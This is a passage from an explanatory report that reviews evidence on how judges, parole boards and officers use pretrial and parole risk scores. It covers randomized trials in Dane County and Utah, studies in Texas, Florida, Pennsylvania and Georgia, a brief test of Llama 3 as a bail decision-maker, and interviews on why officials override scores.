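| Higher score is 5, no violence flag | Small cash bail |
| Either score is 6, or there is a violence flag | Large cash bail |

Daniel, the invented 21-year-old, scores 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest, so the rule recommends small cash bail. If he were 23 with the same record, both scores would be 4 and the rule would recommend a signature bond.

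### Measuring the change in errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues did the main analysis of the trial. They count a false negative when a defendant gets a signature bond and is then arrested again, and a false positive when a defendant gets cash bail but would not have been arrested again on a signature bond.

Because of selective labels, we can't count the total number of false positives, but random assignment still lets us work out how much that number changed. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and let N be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. N is unknown, but it is about the same in both groups.

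| Per 1,000 cases (invented) | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| New arrest (false negatives) | 150 | 156 | +6 |
| No new arrest | 550 | 564 | +14 |
| False positives | N − 550 | N − 564 | −14 |

N cancels out of the change, so showing the score added 6 false negatives and removed 14 false positives, a net reduction of 8 errors.

If a false negative has a weight of 1 and a false positive has a weight of w, showing the score changes the weighted total of errors by 6 − 14w. Showing it is worthwhile if w is more than 6/14, or about 0.43.

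The subtraction works only if the score affects defendants solely through the choice between cash bail and a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees this, but the account by Greiner and colleagues gives reasons to doubt it. People discussed the printout openly at the hearing, so defendants could learn their risk ratings. A bigger problem is that, unless the commissioner specified a level of supervision, the county's pretrial office used the recommended level in cases with a score and its own judgment in the others. If supervision keeps some people out of trouble, N could differ between the two groups, and the subtraction would wrongly count that difference as a change in the judge's errors.

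### Little change in decisions or errors

Imai and colleagues published the first analysis as a draft in 2020 and in a journal in 2023. It covers defendants' first arrests during the trial's first 12 months. They found that the score had little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, with hints that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards risky men. They grouped defendants by how they would have behaved under each possible decision. Nobody can observe this, so the analysis needed stronger assumptions than the later one.

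Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data, with 1,891 cases and a new arrest in 25% of them. Their 2024 preprint gives these figures for how often the judge followed the rule:

| Judge's decision | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as recommended | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail, as recommended | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
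| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Without the score, the judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly over 30% of cases. Showing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). It did not change overall leniency, since the judge gave signature bonds in about 75% of cases either way. He became more lenient with people recommended for a signature bond and harsher with the others, and the two shifts cancelled out.

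These shifts did not significantly change false positives, false negatives or total errors. The same was true for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a real improvement. The size of the uncertainty is visible in the counts that Imai and colleagues published from the earlier version of the data:

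| After a signature bond | Without score (943 cases) | With score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 211 | 202 |
| No new arrest | 494 | 503 |

By this subtraction, showing the score reduced errors by about 1.7 per 100 cases, roughly 1 false negative and 0.7 false positives. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 9 fewer errors per 100 to 6 more. If the score changed only 5.6% of decisions and every change corrected a mistake, errors would have fallen by 5.6 per 100, and a trial of this size would probably not have detected it.

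New arrests may also be the wrong outcome for grading someone who was thinking mainly about missed court dates. The same calculation for missed court dates gives about 0.8 more errors per 100 cases when the score is shown, a difference that is also indistinguishable from zero.

### One commissioner

Commissioner Jason Hanson heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, according to Greiner and colleagues, so almost all of the trial's evidence is about how one person responded to the score. The confidence intervals account for the number of cases, but not for how much another judge's response would have differed from his.

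Hanson told the researchers that when he read the printout, he looked first at the score for missing court and the missed dates behind it, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, and then at the score for a new arrest. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought was too coarse. He gave the recommendation less weight than the scores because he doubted that it was based on evidence. Some of his disagreement with the recommendations therefore reflects his low opinion of them, not of the scores.

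He also said that as he got used to the tool, he became better at guessing the scores in cases where he wasn't shown them. If so, the trial understates the total effect of introducing scores, because he applied some of what he had learned from them to the comparison group. In Green and Chen's experiment, people also made better first guesses after they had seen scores for earlier defendants.

Hanson liked the tool and believed it had improved his decisions. In December 2019, before there were results to share, he told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have had no effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail.

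### The rule without the judge

The trial had no group of cases decided by the rule alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put limits on how well it would have done. In about 21 of every 100 cases where the judge saw no score, the judge gave a signature bond and the rule recommended cash bail. The outcomes of those 21 cases are on record. If 15 of the people stayed out of trouble and 6 were arrested again, the rule would have added 15 false positives and removed 6 false negatives.

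In another 9 cases, the judge set cash bail and the rule recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 9 people would have behaved on a signature bond. Even if all 9 would have stayed out of trouble, the rule would still have made 6 more false positives than the judge (15 − 9). Depending on those 9 cases, the rule would have made between 0 and 18 more total errors than the judge.

The real results are similar. The rule alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, while the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge alone is preferable if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data are inconclusive. The rule was not clearly preferable at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

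When both errors count equally, the trial doesn't show that the rule handles new arrests worse than the judge overall, but it does show this for non-white defendants. The evidence against the rule is stronger for the other two outcomes, missed court dates and new violent arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues report in their preprint that the rule would have made significantly more errors than the judge on both.

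These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, because Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a score at the same release rate. The Dane County rule would have set cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge, so it would probably have made more false positives even if it ranked defendants as well as the judge did. A rule based on the same scores but with higher cutoffs might have done better.

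Two other analyses of the trial also suggest that the tool was too harsh. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a new crime is considered much worse than an unnecessarily harsh decision. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) looks for changes that would improve the scoring rule even under cautious assumptions. If the harm assigned to a new violent crime is low enough, the method classifies some defendants as lower risk, and if the harm is high, it keeps the existing rule.

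Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which showing the score would help most. The best policy they found was to show it only when both scores were fairly high and there was a violence flag. Compared with never showing it, this would lead to one fewer error per 100 cases. Chance could easily produce a gain that small. The gain would also depend on cases with a violence flag, and Hanson said he paid little attention to that flag.

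### A language model as the judge

The same method works for any decision rule that researchers can apply to old cases, including a language model. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open model Meta released in April 2024. For each defendant, they gave it the facts the PSA uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release.

Llama 3 would have made substantially more false positives than the judge, both overall and in every group by race and sex. The differences in false negatives were generally not significant. Llama 3 was therefore harsher than the judge, but its yes-or-no answers don't show how well it could rank defendants. If it had estimated probabilities, the researchers could have chosen a cutoff that set cash bail as often as the judge did. Llama 3 also wasn't given the police account or the lawyers' arguments. It is now more than two years old and far behind current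 models, so the result is little evidence of how they would do.

### The final results

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only about 40% of the cases in the trial and present their findings as an illustration of the method. Danser, Greiner and colleagues had already reported the full results to the county in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

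They again found a modest shift towards the recommendations. For defendants with a score of 5 for a new arrest, the decisions were:

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

But defendants were arrested again in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and the difference was not significant. The score also did not significantly change missed court dates, new violent arrests, days in jail before trial or any measure of racial fairness. This fits Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

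The result on race is more reassuring than an early finding from the trial. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues found that showing the score cut signature bonds from 55% to 34% for white defendants with the harshest recommendation, with no similar drop for Black defendants. They didn't consider this strong evidence of a disparity, because a direct comparison of the two groups was not significant and they had run many tests.

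One of two explanations Danser and colleagues suggest for the lack of effect is that the PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their cases ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. Selective labels may account for part of this, because if the commissioner kept the riskiest high-scoring people in jail, the ones who got out would be safer than their scores indicate.

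Their other explanation is that bail makes little difference to behaviour. They estimate that cash bail, compared with a signature bond, would keep only about 5% of defendants out of trouble and make no difference to the other 95%. Among defendants with a score of 5, the printout led to cash bail for about 13 more people in every 100. If 5% of those 13 were deterred, the score would prevent fewer than one new arrest per 100 such defendants.

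On this account, even a judge who knew exactly what each defendant would do on a signature bond could prevent few arrests by setting cash bail, so the unchanged arrest rate reveals little about the commissioner's forecasts. The final results show that giving him the score did not make the county noticeably safer, but they do not show whether it improved his predictions.

The county extended the tool to all eligible defendants in custody before it had the trial's results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print these defendants' scores from January 3, 2020. Commissioners may still use the scores but do not have to follow the recommendations, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

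### Four counties in Utah

The Harvard lab arranged similar trials elsewhere, including in two Iowa counties, Polk and Linn, and four counties in Utah. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, use 9,855 first-arrest cases from Utah to address the problem that bail may not change what people do. A risk score estimates only what will happen if a judge does nothing. They distinguish four kinds of defendant, according to whether a new arrest would follow:

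| | If released without cash bail | With cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

Cash bail prevents an arrest only for the preventable group, but a risk score doesn't distinguish that group from the hopeless one. The backlash group would be arrested only if the judge set cash bail, for example because they might lose a job while in jail. The proposed triage score would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each group. The researchers have not built one, but they use the trial to show how it could be evaluated.

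The Utah trial avoids some of Dane County's problems. Judges decide from paper files without a hearing, so defendants cannot know whether the judge saw a score. The researchers also had all the information the judges had, including the arresting officer's sworn statement.

Utah's judges were much harsher than their algorithm's recommendations, whereas Dane County's commissioner was more lenient than his. As in Dane County, showing the score moved decisions towards the recommendations, which in Utah meant more leniency. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no score and 23.6% when they had one. They still went against most recommendations for release. By the trial's figures, their decisions matched about 20% of those recommendations without the score and 28% with it.

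The subtraction that Ben-Michael and colleagues used also works for these cases. Per 1,000 defendants, showing the score led to about 53 more releases without cash bail. About 8 more released people were arrested again within two years, and about 45 more were not. False negatives therefore rose by 8 and false positives fell by 45, so total errors fell by about 37. A rough 95% confidence interval is 19 to 53 fewer errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Showing the score would be worthwhile if a false positive is more than about a fifth as bad as a false negative. Imai and colleagues, who weigh the harms in several ways, also find that the case for showing the score is generally stronger the more harmful cash bail is considered to be.

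This is the clearest reduction in errors in either trial, but it may not mean that the judges forecast better. Most defendants in Utah were not arrested again, so releasing more of almost any group would have reduced total errors. About one in six of the additional people released had a new arrest, roughly the same share as among people who got cash bail in the cases without scores. Judges could have produced the same result by becoming more lenient, without getting better at choosing whom to release. But the estimate of one in six is imprecise, so their choices may also have improved somewhat.

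## Other courts and parole agencies: Florida, Texas, Pennsylvania and a study of closer adherence

In Dane County and Utah, cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score. Researchers elsewhere have had to rely instead on the date a score was introduced, the cutoffs between risk categories, or differences between the officials who used it.

### Texas: scores that arrived overnight

On January 14, 2013, Travis County, which includes Austin, began scoring more than three-quarters of the people booked into its jail with the pretrial version of the Ohio Risk Assessment System. It had previously used such scores only in a pilot. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, look for a sudden change in bail decisions on that date, much as Stevenson did in Kentucky.

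A pretrial officer interviews the defendant and adds up points for age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug abuse. The total classifies the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The officer often also makes a recommendation, and passes it to the judge if it favors release. The study therefore measures the effect of the score and the recommendation together.

Release without money bail rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. The 2018 working paper gives similar results, with release rising by 3 to 5 percentage points and detention falling by about 3 points. Sloan and colleagues tested how often chance would produce such a jump in release by repeating the calculation for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had changed. About 98% of those dates gave a smaller increase.

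Neither effect lasted more than two months. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges and pretrial staff, who had been trained around the time the scores were introduced, paid attention at first and then lost interest. The effects of Kentucky's reform also faded, though much more slowly.

Violent arrests before trial did not increase. Arrests for nonviolent crimes rose by about 1 percentage point, but that estimate is uncertain, since only some versions of it are statistically significant, even at a loose threshold. If it is right, then for every 100 defendants, about three fewer stayed in jail and one more was arrested for a nonviolent crime. As in Utah, greater leniency alone could produce that result.

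The changes were two to three times as large for poor defendants, who made up about half of the total, as for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance. Sloan and colleagues did not compare the effects by race. About a tenth of the records don't show whether the defendant was released without money bail. That share did not jump on January 14, so the missing data probably did not create the effect.

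### Florida: scores in bail and sentencing

The defendants in Dressel and Farid's experiment and several later ones came from Broward County's records. The county's judges had COMPAS scores for many of these people. The economist Bo Cowgill (2018) studied how judges used the scores by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoffs between risk categories. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Cowgill points out that judges sometimes use the scores to guide bail, and that longer jail time affects defendants' later behavior, including whether they reoffend.

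This complicates any test of COMPAS on the same records. Suppose a high score keeps a man in jail for an extra month, he loses his job, and he steals after his release. The score will look like a good forecast, although it helped cause the theft. If jail instead frightens him into staying out of trouble, the score will look less accurate than it was.

Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, studied sentencing in the same county. They compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after COMPAS was introduced, and decided what to adjust for by diagramming which facts influence which others. Compared with similar people sentenced before, those rated low risk were much less likely to be confined and those rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

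An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Before judges see the scores, they lock up 50% of Black defendants and 50% of white defendants. Afterwards they treat people with the same score alike, whatever their race, and lock up 30% of those with low scores and 60% of those with high scores. If half of Black defendants and four-fifths of white defendants have low scores, confinement falls to 45% for Black defendants and 36% for white defendants, which opens a gap of 9 points.

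Anything else that changed in Broward County's courts between the two periods could have contributed to these results. The study also covers sentences, not later crimes, so it can't show whether the judges locked up the right people. In Virginia, scores also led courts to treat low-risk and high-risk people more differently, but there the lighter sentences for low-risk people and the heavier ones for high-risk people cancelled out, and incarceration did not fall.

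### Pennsylvania: forecasts for a parole board

Pennsylvania's governor ordered a review of the parole system in 2008, after two people on parole shot and killed two police officers. The review led to a machine-learning model that gave the parole board one of three forecasts for each prisoner: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest. It also rated each forecast's reliability as low, medium or high. Berk, who helped develop the model, evaluates it in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2016).

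The forecasts came into use gradually between July and December 2012, and many were not ready in time for the prisoner's interview, so Berk could compare prisoners whose forecasts reached the board with those whose forecasts came too late. At first parole hearings, the board released 62% of prisoners without a forecast and 58% of those with one.

The two groups differed somewhat because staff gave priority to people convicted of violent crimes. Across all hearings, these people made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without. The board paroled 52% of people convicted of violent crimes and 62% of other prisoners. If the imbalance was the same at first hearings, it would explain about 2 of the 4 points (20% of 10 points).

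Berk also shows the parole rate for each kind of forecast. These are the rates where the model rated its forecast as highly reliable:

| Forecast | Nonviolent conviction, board without forecast | Nonviolent conviction, board with forecast | Violent conviction, board without forecast | Violent conviction, board with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
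| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

Even without the forecasts, the board had other risk assessments and much of the same information, and it mostly favoured the people the model rated safest. Berk concludes that the overall pattern of releases did not change in this period. The parole rate did fall from 54% to 39% among people convicted of a nonviolent crime whom the model predicted would commit a violent one. Forecasts could add the most information about these prisoners, since their convictions gave no warning of violence. But this is one large change among many small ones in the table, and Berk does not single it out.

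He looks instead for changes in individual decisions. He trained a second model on the decisions the board made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 prisoners whom the board had considered without them. The model would have denied parole to 17% of those the board released and granted it to 48% of those the board refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally. At a parole rate of 62%, the model disagreed with about 29% of the board's decisions. Berk's models of the board got about 30% of its decisions wrong anyway, so the disagreements could all be errors by the model.

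Berk compared re-arrests among people paroled before and after the forecasts became available for most cases, adjusting for a steady trend over time. The odds of a violent arrest under supervision, compared with no arrest, fell by 34%, and the odds of a nonviolent arrest fell by 19%. By his figures, about 35 of every 100 parolees would have been arrested within two years just before the change, and about 30 just after.

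It is hard to see how the board's decisions could have caused this drop. To cut arrests by 5 per 100 through better choices alone, the board would have had to replace about one parolee in eight with someone 40 percentage points less likely to be arrested. Berk acknowledges that the drop may look too good to be true. He suggests that the board may have used the forecasts more after the introductory period, but also that changes in prison or supervision practices around the same time may have inflated the estimate. When he allowed the trend over time to curve, the estimates stayed about as large but became much less certain.

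Berk had projected that relying on the forecasts alone would cut re-arrests by about half. That rule would have released only people forecast to avoid arrest, so the projection does not compare the board and the model at the same release rate. He gives no results by race.

### Judges who follow recommendations more often

Officials in Texas and Pennsylvania could ignore what they were shown. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, examines what would happen if bail judges followed recommendations more closely. It compares defendants assigned to judges who often follow recommendations for release with defendants assigned to judges who seldom do, and no judge was made to follow them more closely. Of the judges, 15% followed fewer than 40% of these recommendations,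 and 22% followed more than 70%.

The judges who followed recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the less compliant judges followed more recommendations, they could release more people and narrow the racial gap without harming public safety.

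But a judge who released everybody without looking at the scores would have followed every recommendation for release. The study is therefore largely a comparison of lenient judges with strict ones. Its main finding is that the strict judges jailed many more people with no visible gain in safety, which would fit Danser and colleagues' suggestion that bail conditions in Dane County did little to change behaviour. The study doesn't show that the scores helped judges choose whom to release. Showing that would require a comparison at equal release rates, like the one Angelova and colleagues made.

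The prediction about less compliant judges also depends on their differing from the others only in how often they follow recommendations, and not, for example, in how much supervision and treatment they order. Half of the variation in this rate was unrelated to anything Anwar and colleagues knew about the judges.

New York City's records suggest why following recommendations could reduce disparity. The city's tool recommended release on recognizance for 79% of people charged with violent felonies between 2021 and 2023, but judges granted it to only 25%, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). Among those the tool recommended, judges granted it to 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people. These differences would have disappeared if judges had followed every recommendation.

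The Data Collaborative for Justice links them to judges' tendency to give extra weight to criminal history and living situation, which the tool had already counted. Green and Chen's participants seemed to make the same mistake. Anwar and colleagues also found that judges who overrode recommendations often penalized criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did.

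Albright describes a 2024 study by Hausman, who found that U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement released detainees half as often after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing recommendations alone.

### Georgia: parole officers who override the score

Parole officers in Georgia decide how closely to supervise people who have left prison. A score from 1 to 10 comes with a recommendation: standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 and 10. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examine what happens when officers override it. (Powell worked for the state agency that employs the officers.)

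They studied 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff, meaning 5, 6, 8 or 9. Officers followed the recommendation in 74% of cases, chose stricter supervision in 15% and chose lighter supervision in 11%. These are the shares arrested again within three years:

| Officer's decision | Cases | Arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
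| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

After adjustment for criminal history and other factors, re-arrest rates were 5 to 8 percentage points lower under stricter supervision and not significantly different under lighter supervision. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion improves on the algorithm, because officers assign strict supervision to people who benefit from it and spare people who don't need it.

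The study's main weakness is that officers chose whom to supervise more strictly. Assamidanov and Powell say parolees were assigned to officers at random, but their main analysis compares parolees who got an override with those who didn't. They argue that officers chose riskier people, so the true benefit of strict supervision is probably larger than it appears. The people chosen did have more violent convictions, but they were also slightly older, had served longer sentences and had fewer arrests for drug and property crimes, which could make them less likely to be arrested again for anything. If so, part of the difference between the groups would have existed without the override.

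Even if strict supervision did prevent arrests, it might have worked just as well on people chosen by the score or by lottery. The result for lighter supervision is better evidence of how well officers chose. If supervision generally prevents arrests, reducing it should lead to more arrests, unless officers picked people who would manage without it. The two findings together are modest evidence that officers used private information well, but only if strict supervision did prevent arrests.

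By the study's figures, officers also gave about 17% of Black parolees and 13% of white parolees stricter supervision than the score recommended. Differences in the two groups' offences may explain some of that gap.

### Leniency, accuracy and disparity

| | Leniency | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis County, adoption of scores | More releases, for about two months | No clear evidence of a change | Possibly larger benefit for poor defendants |
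| Broward County, COMPAS at sentencing | Less confinement | Not tested | Racial gap widened |
| Pennsylvania, forecasts for the parole board | Little change, perhaps slightly harsher | Possibly better, but other changes could explain the drop in arrests | Not tested |
| RAND, judges who follow recommendations more | Many more releases | Not tested at equal release rates | Racial gap smaller |
| Georgia, officers' overrides | More often stricter than lighter | Possibly better than the score, if officers did not choose safer people | Stricter overrides more common for Black parolees |

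Disparity moved in opposite directions in Broward County and the RAND study, possibly because judges used the tools differently. In Broward County, judges treated people with low and high scores more differently than before, so racial differences in the scores carried over into sentences. Judges who follow most recommendations for release instead treat everyone below a cutoff alike. New York's cutoff was generous enough that the tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of people. With a cutoff like that, most members of every group fall below it, and their scores no longer affect whether they go home.

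## Why judges depart from the scores: interviews and elections

Court records show when a judge overrode a recommendation but seldom explain why. Suppose a rule recommends releasing Daniel, the invented shoplifter, and the judge jails him. She may think the score gives too little weight to his missed court date. She may know something the score leaves out, such as his plan to move to another state. She may have a goal besides prediction, such as getting him off drugs. Or she may be concerned about the blame she would face if she released him and he hurt someone.

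Overrides based on doubts or extra facts could make decisions more accurate, because both concern how likely Daniel is to get into trouble. Overrides based on other goals or on exposure could do so only by luck. Even doubts and extra facts must be strong to improve accuracy. Suppose a judge jails ten people whose scores imply a 30% risk. If the scores are right, she prevents three false negatives but makes seven false positives. When both errors count equally, she reduces the total only if more than five of the ten would have gotten into trouble, so she has to pick people who are much riskier than their scores imply.

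### Judges who never looked

Some judges depart from a recommendation only because they haven't noticed it. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) studied a sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in July 2020. She interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision.

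The tool adds up points for facts such as age, gender and prior convictions, but judges never see the total. The sentencing form shows the same label, "Additional Information", for low-risk and high-risk defendants, which suggests that the judge order a report on the defendant's background. For those in between, the form shows "NA". An earlier version showed judges the score and how it compared with other people's, but the commission removed both after years of mostly hostile public testimony.

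The most common reason judges ignored the tool was that they did not find it useful. Some ordered a background report in every trial case, others almost never did, and none of them wanted to change. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, since in many counties they contain little that a judge can't learn by talking to the defendant. Many judges also didn't know where the recommendation appeared or what it meant, partly because the pandemic had disrupted the commission's training. One judge, who did not believe that the county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

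The sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin have argued that professionals resist algorithms because they fear losing their skills and being monitored. Pruss heard some of this, including from a judge who said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing, and a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case. Of four judges who strongly favoured such tools, only one regularly consulted the tool Pruss studied. Pruss therefore puts more blame on organisational factors: counties' different practices for background reports, the changes the commission made under public pressure, and poor ways of getting information to judges.

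Her explanation is convincing for this tool, but the tool hides its forecast, so her interviews can't show how judges respond to one. She also interviewed only 15 of the 86 judges she approached. Some refused because they knew nothing about the tool, so judges in general may have used it even less than those she interviewed. The commission's analysis also suggests that judges made little use of the tool, since it found no change in how often they ordered reports after the tool arrived.

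### Staff who shape the score first

The score a judge sees may reflect another person's judgment as well as a calculation. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) draws on interviews with 74 people, mostly pretrial officers and their supervisors, and on visits to eight jurisdictions. Forty-eight of the interviews were in Virginia, where officers question defendants in jail and score them with a bail instrument that is separate from the state's sentencing tools.

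Some of the answers depend on which officer is asking. One officer counted a defendant as employed if he worked 20 hours a week, including informal work. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. The state's manual lists past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but doesn't specify how far back to look. One officer looked for explicit evidence, such as a drug conviction, drug counselling or a positive test, while an officer in another jurisdiction relied only on her conversations with defendants.

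A difference like this could decide Daniel's case under the Kentucky points described earlier. With no verified address or means of support, he had 14 points and was rated high risk. If an officer accepted his odd jobs as support, he would have 13 points, and the law would recommend releasing him without money bail. The officer's answer might be more truthful, but it would not necessarily improve the forecast, because developers choose a formula's weights using past officers' answers, and those officers may have defined employment differently.

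When a defendant was close to the line between two recommendations, one Virginia officer changed the answers about employment and drugs to see whether the recommendation changed. He sometimes kept the change if he thought it legitimate. In court data, the judge would then appear to follow the score, although the officer had in effect already overridden it. If officers elsewhere do this too, comparisons of defendants just above and just below a cutoff become less reliable, because an officer may have chosen which side some of them fell on.

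Sometimes the judge receives no score. Officers in one jurisdiction told Riley that jail staff did not always offer defendants the interview, and the officers suspected the staff of falsely reporting refusals to save themselves work. A public defender said that courts hold a missing score against a defendant if a note records that he did not cooperate.

Virginia's officers can also override the recommendation openly, by writing a justification for the court. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15% of cases, but officers can get around the limit by describing worrying circumstances in the report without changing the recommendation. Riley classifies such behaviour by whether rules govern it, whether it leaves a record, who can see it and whether it breaks a rule. By these criteria, a changed answer about employment is much harder to detect than a judge's override in open court.

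Kentucky has reduced this discretion by calculating PSA scores in state-run call centres, without an interview. But its officers still write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use, which they can use to steer a judge towards release or detention.

### Doubts and extra facts

Judges' doubts about risk scores are easier to study in courts where judges see and discuss the scores. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts and spent 50 hours observing one of those courts.

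Many of the judges thought the scores gave too much weight to old convictions, unemployment or a lack of schooling. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score came from a long criminal history. She could be right if the formula gives a conviction from decades ago the same points as a recent one. But the tools in all four courts already used age, so she may have counted the defendant's age twice. That would have made her more lenient, although double-counting usually makes judges harsher.

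A judge who doubts a forecast can improve on it only by weighing the same facts better than the formula does. In the mid-Atlantic city, even the better judges would have done slightly worse than the score if they had relied only on the facts behind it. Doubt is more reasonable in unusual cases, because the formula is based on few similar ones. One officer Riley interviewed was reluctant to accept a plain recommendation of release for a person charged with arson who had no criminal record, and preferred to add a supervision plan. But knowing little about a defendant is not evidence that he is dangerous, and a clean record usually suggests lower risk.

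Departures based on facts the score leaves out are more promising. Esthappan watched Judge Garcia order detention for a man charged with a violent felony involving a gun with a high-capacity magazine. When his lawyer pointed out his low score, Garcia answered that the charge outweighed it. The score did not take the weapon into account. Knowing about it could have made her decision more accurate only if people with such weapons get into trouble more often than others with the same score. She might also have detained him because she considered the offence especially serious, or because she feared headlines if he used such a gun again. Any of these motives would have led to the same order.

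Judges can also use extra facts badly. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city were much less likely than the others to release defendants who had no telephone number, although lacking one did little to predict misconduct. Overriding a score because of an extra fact can raise accuracy only if the judge knows which facts matter, and bail judges get little feedback to learn this from.

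### Goals besides prediction

Some officials accept the forecast but have a goal it doesn't measure. One Virginia officer told Riley that she would not recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user with no family or friends, because he would end up back in jail or dead. She was partly predicting a new arrest, but she was also trying to prevent an overdose, which doesn't count as pretrial misconduct. If she kept a man in jail who would otherwise have died of an overdose, a study that measured only missed court dates and arrests would count her decision as a mistake. The risk of an overdose doesn't make jail the right choice, and another officer might recommend release with drug counselling.

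In Pennsylvania, a background report can take 60 days or more. One judge told Pruss that they would not keep a defendant in jail for another eight weeks just because a computer program had suggested a report. Most of the judges she interviewed also gave more weight to employment, drug use and signs of increasing violence than to the overall chance of a new conviction. Judges in Virginia showed mercy to young defendants and complained in a survey about the shortage of treatment programmes. Overriding a score for reasons like these does not show that a judge forecasts poorly.

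### Protection from blame

Judges and officers talked openly about the risks their decisions posed to themselves. In the southern court that Esthappan studied, judges had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in the next day's paper. Many judges worried about the public reaction to a mistaken release, while mistaken detentions drew no similar scrutiny.

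Pretrial officers can pass the risk of a release on to the judge. One told Riley that he recommended against release for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, and preferred to "let the judge override me." Another did the same for people charged with sexual offences against children because of how a release would look, while acknowledging that these defendants usually had no criminal record. Neither argued that the forecast was wrong. After prosecutors blamed officers for the tool's recommendations, one agency printed a disclaimer on every report that its staff did not necessarily agree with the tool.

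Exposure to blame can also make judges follow a score. One judge told Esthappan that he sometimes cited the score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. In the court Esthappan observed, judges opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions, and said "despite the risk score" when they went against it. A national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019), which Esthappan cites, found that 63% of judges always or often agreed with the scores, while 79% always or often decided in line with the recommendations. So at least 16% often decided in line with the recommendations but did not often agree with the scores. Their reasons could include habit or lack of time as well as fear of blame. One judge in Esthappan's study relied on the number most when he had no time to read the file.

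Esthappan concludes that judges mainly invoke scores to justify harsh decisions. The interviews support the narrower claim that judges cite scores when it suits them, but the examples include lenient decisions as well as harsh ones. The judge facing an unhappy victim used a score to justify release, and Judge Garcia rejected one to be lenient. Esthappan notes that the study did not systematically measure how these practices affected release decisions.

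### What changes before an election

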